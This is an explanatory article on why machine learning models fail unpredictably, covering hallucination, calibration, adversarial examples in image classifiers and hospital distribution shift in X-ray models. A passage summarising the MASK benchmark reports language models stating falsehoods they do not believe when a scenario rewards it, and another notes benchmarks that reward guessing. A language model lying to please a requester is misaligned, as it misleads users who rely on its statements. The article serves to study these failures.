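# Unpredictable errors in machine learning: failures under small input changes, and fabricated output

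## How learned models work and what counts as an unpredictable error

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out the rule for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Image classifiers, tools that analyze X-rays and the language models behind chatbots are all built this way. These systems are often right, but their errors tend to be hard to anticipate. A model can handle thousands of inputs correctly and fail on one that looks almost the same, or describe an invented court case in the same tone as a real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed survey of the evidence on AI risks, cites this unpredictability as one reason for concern about failures. Another is that users tend to trust confident-sounding output without checking it.

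### A function fitted to examples

A learned model is a mathematical function. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and computes an output from that input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training the weights are arbitrary and the outputs worthless. Training runs the model on example inputs $x_i$ whose correct outputs $y_i$ the developers already have, measures how far off each output is (the "loss"), and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. Over very many rounds this searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

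$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Because that formula does not include the reason an answer is right, a model can learn to use any feature of the input that lowers the loss. This includes shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but are not what makes it correct.

Developers then run the finished model on examples they held back from training and count the share it gets right. This share, called test accuracy, is an average that estimates the chance of a right answer on inputs from one distribution, meaning how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. Suppose a model reads forms, and gets 99% of typed forms right but only 60% of handwritten ones. On a test set of 900 typed and 100 handwritten forms, it gets 891 + 60 out of 1,000 right, or 95.1%. In an office where half the forms are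 handwritten, the same model with the same weights gets 79.5% right.

Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on a distribution shift. A perturbation is a change to a single input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy under either.

Ordinary software also fails unexpectedly, but engineers can usually find the cause afterwards. In July 2024 a software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed the computers that loaded it. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one component expected 20 input values, but the update made it read a 21st, past the end of its data. The company could name the missing test and state that this particular failure will not happen again.

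Nobody can yet write a report like that for most errors of a learned model. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and what it has learned is spread across them, so researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers can try to repair an error by training the model further on the kind of input it failed on, but this changes weights that other answers also depend on. *AI RMF 1.0*, the 2023 risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the effect of training changes among the ways AI risks differ from those of traditional software. It also lists a more basic problem, the difficulty of determining what to test.

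### Text, one token at a time

A large language model is a learned model that takes in text and outputs a list of probabilities, one for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. To write an answer, a program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking the token is called sampling. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might assign 0.85 to "Canberra", 0.10 to "Sydney", and the rest to other tokens. With these made-up numbers, one answer in ten would name Sydney. Later tokens would then follow on from "Sydney", and the paragraph would read just as smoothly. The program doesn't look anything up unless developers add a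 search tool or a database.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.16 if that probability was 0.85, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Pretraining produces a "base model" that continues text in the manner of its training data. In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it on sample answers, then rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a program's checks. Predicting text, pleasing raters and passing checks all overlap with giving accurate information, but none of them is the same as giving accurate information.

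### What people mean by "unpredictable"

The word covers at least three situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Sampling is one cause of this variation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it by running each task several times with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files. An agent scores 1 for consistency on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A high score therefore doesn't mean the agent is correct. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, use the term "stable error" for a wrong answer that recurs whenever the question is asked again, so repeating the question doesn't help detect it.

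*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of who should bear the burden of proof when AI causes harm, points out that "frozen" systems are also unpredictable, though people often attribute unpredictability to systems that keep learning while in use. The function a model computes is strongly non-linear, so an almost imperceptible change in the input can change the output abruptly. Anyone can run a fixed model to see its output for a given input, but this doesn't show whether the output is correct, and it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

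A model's error rate can be well known even when nobody can predict which answers will be wrong. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly. If both wrong answers are on questions about events before 1900, and the user knows this, the user can send those questions to a person and rely on the rest. If nobody knows which two are wrong, the user has to doubt all 100. Checking ten answers at random finds at least one error 19% of the time and both less than 1% of the time. To be sure of catching both, someone has to check nearly every answer, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

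Whether an error is unpredictable also depends on who or what is predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adopts a definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, in which predictability lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about the outcome, and argues that any prediction must account for the human user and the context of use. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean that the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An experienced user may know of a weakness that never shows up in the confidence scores, and the scores may also flag errors that no user would have suspected. A claim that an error was unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies whether the user, the developer or the model's own confidence failed to predict it.

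### Kinds of wrong output

Fabrication is output that states invented content as fact. Most researchers call it "hallucination". In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST prefers "confabulation" and notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they make software sound human. A fabrication is wrong for a different reason than other wrong outputs. Most of the examples use the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932.

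| Kind | What makes it wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | A slip in the working, or a false claim picked up from the training text | Asked in 2026 for the bridge's age, the model outputs 84 years instead of 94 |
| Fabrication | The content has no source at all | For an obscure footbridge, the model outputs an exact opening date and an engineer who never existed |
| Unfaithfulness | The output conflicts with a document the user supplied | The pasted article gives 1932 and the summary gives 1923 |
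| Lie | The output conflicts with the model's own answer to a neutral question, and is meant to be believed | Asked plainly, the model outputs 1932; writing for a souvenir seller who wants an older bridge, it outputs 1905 |

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. NIST counts output that diverges from the prompt, or that contradicts the model's earlier statements, as confabulation, so its definition includes unfaithfulness. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), defines an "extrinsic" hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data and an "intrinsic" one as output inconsistent with the input. By that definition, a model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text is wrong but not hallucinating, and so is one whose information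 has gone out of date. The distinction seems sensible, since the remedies differ, but outsiders will struggle to apply it because companies disclose little about their training data. The choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), so two "hallucination rates" may not measure the same thing.

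The cause is also disputed. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of the way generative models approximate their training data, and gives next-token prediction as an example. Kalai and colleagues reject explanations based on word-by-word prediction. They point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They argue that the errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language.

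*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the receiver take it as true. The researchers measure a model's "belief" by asking neutral questions several times and keeping only consistent answers. They then put the model in a scenario that rewards a false statement and compare its response with those answers. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The term "lie" needs some care here, because the researchers wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. Still, the result is good evidence that a method can reduce mistakes without reducing lying. Fabrication is not lying under this definition, because the model has no settled answer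 for an invented date to contradict.

### Calibration, AUROC and abstention

Not knowing which two of 100 answers are wrong would be much less of a problem if the model attached a useful confidence to each answer. Two separate properties make confidence useful.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that gives ten answers at 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if eight are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are. To get a single figure, researchers group answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps weighted by group size. For example, if five of ten answers at 80% confidence are right and six of ten at 60% are right, the average gap is (30 + 0) / 2 = 15 points.

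A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reader find its errors. A model that is right 98% of the time could attach "98% confident" to every answer. That figure would be correct, but it would not distinguish the two wrong answers in every hundred from the rest.

The user in that case needs confidences that rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. Of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random confidences give an AUROC of 0.5 on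 average, and so does giving every answer the same confidence if ties count as half. An AUROC of 1 on the 100 questions would put the two wrong answers at the bottom of the list, where a user could find them quickly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, even though confidences that had been well calibrated would now be too low.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or outputs that it does not know. If one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 90 right, and another abstains on ten and gets 88 right, the first gives ten wrong answers and the second gives two. The first still scores higher, 90 to 88, if the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, so a developer who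 tunes a model for high scores on them is tuning it to guess.

### Why results need dates

All of these quantities describe a particular model at a particular time, and published evaluations lag behind model releases. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models. The median age of the newest model in a publication more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell modestly in 2026. Of the 2026 publications on models with an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Slow peer review explains only part of this lag, because for about four in five of the journal articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

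A newer model does not by itself make an old finding false, as Gabashvili notes. The newer model may fail in the same way, but the reader cannot assume that it does. The reader may also need the model's name as well as its date, because models available at the same time can behave differently. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The same company's DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was already available. It spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

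## Image classifiers and small changes to a photograph

A change too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier give a photograph the wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. These changes are found by deliberate search, but they are also relevant to accidental errors because they show that a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor predictor of its behavior on photographs that look the same to people.

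### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the common assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will also label nearly identical images correctly. For each image, they searched by computer for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, and they always found one that was hard to see. They named the altered images "adversarial examples". AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, mislabeled a series of altered photographs as "ostrich".

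Random noise had much less effect than these designed changes. On handwritten digits, the designed changes left no classifications correct, while noise about 16 times as strong left about half correct, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Images altered to mislead one model also misled others, although the share varied from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. Some also misled networks trained on entirely different images.

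*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted every color value by 0.007 on the network's scale, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. GoogLeNet labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, so anyone relying on the confidence score would have trusted the wrong label more than the right one.

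### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Take a classifier that multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score, where a high score means "panda". Changing each input by a small amount $\eta_i$ gives

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+\eta_i)=\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_i w_i\eta_i$$

If no single change may be larger than $\epsilon$, the last sum is largest when every $\eta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, because every product is then positive. The score rises by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score by the same amount.

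A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three color values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a panda, a classifier that was 99% confident has a score of 4.6. The change lowers the score to −5.9, or 0.3% confidence.

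If the signs are random instead, each input adds or subtracts 0.00007, and these shifts mostly cancel out. The typical total shift is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$ × 0.00007, or about 0.03. The chance that a random change moves the score by even one point is less than 1 in $10^{294}$. A developer could therefore test millions of randomly altered copies, find no errors, and correctly conclude that the classifier withstands random noise. Anyone who knew the weights could still calculate the harmful change immediately. Larger images widen the gap between the two shifts, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random one only with its square root.

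This fully explains the sensitivity of a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the aligned change raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same sum to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. The original image and its altered version lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network's output bends more often along the harmful direction than along a random one. The sum still shows how invisible changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are so sensitive or what their weights are responding to.

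### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weights are responding to real information. They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image, such as how furry the picture looks. Let the label $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

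$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

Suppose ear shape has an average agreement of 0.8, and an invisible change to the photograph can lower it to 0.7. Ear shape is then still useful. A faint texture might have an average agreement of only 0.2, which an invisible change can lower by 0.5, to −0.3. The texture then points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss.

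To check that such fragile features exist, the researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture faintly so that a standard classifier gave it a particular wrong label. They then relabelled each picture with that wrong label, so that every cat might be labelled "dog" and every dog "horse". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If the faint patterns had been meaningless, the classifier could only have learned to call cats dogs, and would have scored close to zero. It scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A classifier trained with randomly chosen wrong labels scored 63.3%, and one trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the corresponding scores were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%.

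This would also explain why one altered image can mislead several networks. If the fragile patterns are in the data, networks trained separately will tend to learn the same ones.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six replies published in the journal Distill. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both skeptical at first, but each independently rebuilt the relabeling experiment and got the same result. Goh found that traces of visible features contribute a little when the wrong labels are random, but found no sign of this when each class always gets the same wrong label. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing about real pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are simply defects of a model. Eric Wallace showed that a classifier trained on another model's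 ordinary mistakes also does well on real pictures, which suggests that the labels themselves can pass on what the first model learned. The original team answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never meant to rule out defects as a cause. In response to Wallace, they argued that a second model can only benefit from the features the first one passes on if those features help to classify real pictures. That seems right, and it is consistent with their main claim.

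Papers differ on how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, treated them as useful predictors that people happen not to perceive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this view by training networks, with and without labels, on images that contained only fragile features, then measuring how well a simple classifier could work from what the networks had learned. On one collection, training with labels preserved 64.5% of the accuracy that normal images give. A method that learns by comparing images preserved 7.4%, and one that learns by removing noise from images preserved 14.1%. For robust features, all three figures were above 77%. Fragile features therefore look more like shortcuts for the labeling task than properties of the objects pictured. *Adversarial Samples Are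 Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both causes and offers a way to separate adversarial examples that exploit fragile features from those that don't.

A more recent explanation is that the weakness comes from overlap in how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a layer can represent more features than it has units, provided that few are present at once. The features must then overlap, so each one slightly activates others. This leakage is small on normal images, but a designed change can nudge many features together so that their leakage into one target adds up, much as in the linear sum. In small artificial networks that packed 100 features into 20 units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training the networks to resist designed changes reduced the overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues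 (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also found in artificial settings that overlap is enough to create the weakness. The evidence for real image classifiers is indirect, because nobody can yet measure their overlap. Researchers have not settled on one explanation, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that the weakness comes from the very high dimension of the set of images that a network treats as the same thing.

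### A test set rebuilt from the original recipe

Accuracy can also fall on images that nobody designed to fool a classifier. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original builders' steps. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, they collected photographs from Flickr, as the original builders had, with a similar range of upload dates. They gave paid workers nearly the same task as before, selecting the images that show the named object, and kept ten images per class.

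Existing classifiers were less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The researchers had done their best to avoid this distribution shift.

With 10,000 images, chance could move a score by about one point either way. The results didn't fit the worry that years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the old scores. The newest models had the most tuning behind them and would have lost the most if this were the cause, but they tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They had recorded what share of workers selected each image, so they could show how much this matters by comparing three test sets of correctly labeled photographs from the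 same source. In the set described so far, the average share was 73%, and accuracy averaged 11.8 points below the original. In a second set, with an average share of 85%, it was 3.2 points below, and in a third, with 93%, it was 2.1 points above.

But the 73% version was supposed to match the original, whose images had an average share of 71%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it didn't. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured share was noisy, and the noise does not cancel out. Suppose half of all workers would select a hard image and 90% would select an easy one. Suppose also that nine in ten ImageNet images are easy, while nine in ten of the new candidates from Flickr are hard. Among the ImageNet images that exactly seven of ten workers selected, about 18% are hard. Among the new candidates with seven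 votes, about 95% are hard, and most of these got a few extra votes by chance. Matching images by their number of votes therefore replaces easy images with hard ones.

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement with 40 workers per image. On average, 85.2% of workers judged that an original image matched its label, compared with 80.7% for the new images. After correcting for the bias, they found that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop on ImageNet therefore came from images that people also found less clear. This may not be true of CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images as on the old.

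### What adversarial training gains and costs

The main defense against designed changes is adversarial training. For each training image, the computer looks for a change that raises the loss under the current weights, and then trains the model to give the altered image its correct label. In place of the average loss, training lowers the average of the worst losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\;\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

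In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training to reduce a digit classifier's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected, because random changes tend to cancel each other out. The improved model was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the images it still got wrong.

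*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the drawbacks of this protection across 186 robust classifiers published up to 2024. The table gives averages for three of its four tests. Color values run from 0 to 255. The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Largest change per color value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
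|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of altered images correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. Both the fragile-features account and the overlap account predict that robust models will be less accurate on unaltered images. A model that stops using fragile features loses information that helps on normal photographs, and a model with less overlap can represent fewer features. This loss of accuracy may be avoidable, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds that classifier.

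Adversarial training also gives only narrow protection. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier on their new CIFAR-10 images, it lost about as much accuracy as any other model with the same original score.

Adversarial robustness does not mean that a classifier categorizes images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the strongest robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but this figure means little on its own, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers and the average therefore had to be 50%. A fairer test used 17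 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Models that combine images and text have the same weakness. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned pictures and classifies a photograph by picking the written label that fits it best. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP classified 59.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but 1.2% of altered ones. TeCoA, a version of CLIP with adversarial training, reached 18.9% on altered pictures but fell to 34.9% on unaltered ones.

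Newer methods seem to avoid much of this loss. The same paper proposes one that tunes the prompts given to the model, which scored 66.0% on unaltered images and 58.4% on altered ones. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) concentrates its protection in the network's early layers and keeps 64% to 67% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier methods. Its best version averages 57.2% on altered images. A weak search for harmful changes can make scores on altered images too high, and the editors of the Distill discussion warned that even very careful researchers can use one by accident.

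## Medical models that fail at a new hospital

A medical model can do well on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data and noticeably worse on patients elsewhere, even when nobody has altered the images. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, and a test on patients from the original hospital doesn't measure the effect of this distribution shift.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

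Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, and a network in Indiana. They trained one image classifier on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, holding back some patients for testing. They used the Indiana X-rays only to test these classifiers. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without.

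| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on their own. Both also scored lower on X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to rule out chance.

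The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931, which overstated how well it found pneumonia. When the researchers tested each hospital's patients separately, the same model scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was about as good as its scores within either training hospital. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore looks like the worst failure of any of the models, but the model had not become worse at finding pneumonia.

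### The hospital as a shortcut

The score is inflated because about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at NIH.

Suppose two hospitals with these rates each supply 1,000 X-rays, and a model ignores the lungs entirely. It gives every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one. The first hospital has 340 X-rays with pneumonia and 660 without, and the second has 10 with and 990 without. That makes 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 possible pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. The model ranks 340 × 990 = 336,600 pairs correctly. It gives equal scores in 234,300 pairs, where both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these count as half. The AUROC is therefore

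$$\frac{336{,}600+\tfrac12\times 234{,}300}{577{,}500}\approx 0.79$$

Ranking patients by hospital alone gives everyone at the same hospital the same score, so the AUROC within either hospital is 0.5. Zech and colleagues found that this ranking gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the real test set, where NIH supplied most of the X-rays without pneumonia.

A model can only use this shortcut if it can recognize the hospital from the image. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden which hospital an image came from, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

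This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia models used it. To test whether they did, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The imbalance therefore raised the score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. It is less clear whether the imbalance lowered the score in Indiana, because the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

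Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network always distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two units used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

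Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then pass tests at any hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Types of distribution shift

Let $x$ be an X-ray and $y$ its correct label. A distribution gives the probability of each pair, which can be split in two ways:

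$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Researchers name the types of shift after the part that changes.

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of images, while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Patients at Mount Sinai were 63 years old on average and those at NIH were 47, so the two hospitals produced different kinds of chest images. If a given image is equally likely to indicate pneumonia at both hospitals, this difference is pure covariate shift. A model trained at one hospital may still do badly at the other because its training data contained fewer of the kinds of images that are common there.

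Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, how common each answer is, while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. The rates of 34% and 1% would be an example if X-rays with pneumonia looked alike at both hospitals. Suppose a model flags 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. Per 1,000 patients at the first hospital, it flags 272 with pneumonia and 132 without, so 67% of its alarms are right. At the second hospital, it flags 8 with pneumonia and 198 without, so only 4% are right. The AUROC doesn't change, because it compares X-rays with pneumonia to X-rays without, however many there are of each. Label shift alone therefore can't explain why the Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH.

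Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, which means the same image can have different correct answers at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two hospitals used. A doubtful image could therefore be positive at Mount Sinai and negative at NIH. More training data from Mount Sinai would not teach a model the NIH rule.

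Real hospitals usually differ in all of these ways at once, and Zech and colleagues could not separate the causes in their data.

### A mathematical limit on the damage

It would help to know in advance how bad the errors at a new hospital could get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for classifiers that answer yes or no. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ at the old hospital (the "source") and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate at the new one (the "target"). Leaving out a term for sampling error,

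$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda$$

The quantity $d$ measures how different the images are at the two hospitals. Any two classifiers of the same type as $h$ may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other, and $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The quantity $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

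To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. At the new hospital, $h$ can only be wrong where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher than at the old hospital. At the old hospital, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. The error rates of $h^*$ at the two hospitals sum to $\lambda$, so adding these terms gives the bound.

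If a model has a 5% error rate at the old hospital, $\tfrac12 d$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 4%, then its error rate at the new hospital is at most 19%. It could even be below 5%.

A hospital can estimate $d$ from images alone, but not $\lambda$, which depends on the correct diagnoses at the new hospital. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this kind always contain such a term. $\lambda$ can be large even when the two hospitals' images look identical. If the hospitals would label the same image differently 20% of the time, any classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 20%, so $\lambda$ is at least 20%.

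The bound is too loose to be useful for the chest X-rays. Consider a network that outputs "yes" for NIH X-rays and "no" for Mount Sinai ones, and another that always outputs "no". They disagree on 99.95% of X-rays at NIH and 0.02% at Mount Sinai, so $\tfrac12 d$ is at least 0.999 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. In practice, the AUROC of the NIH model fell only from 0.750 to 0.695. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every classifier of the same type, including one that responds only to the metal token.

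### Models that pass the same test and then differ

Shortcuts like these raise the test score, so any model trained on the same data will tend to learn them. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, so a skin cancer classifier can gain accuracy by detecting the ink. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate cause of failure. Training is underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on the usual test. The test then cannot identify which of these models will work elsewhere, so whether the developer gets one that does is a matter of chance.

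One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknown numbers: $\beta$, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and $D$, the number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$ per day, so early data reveal only this difference. The rate is 0.2 both with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second.

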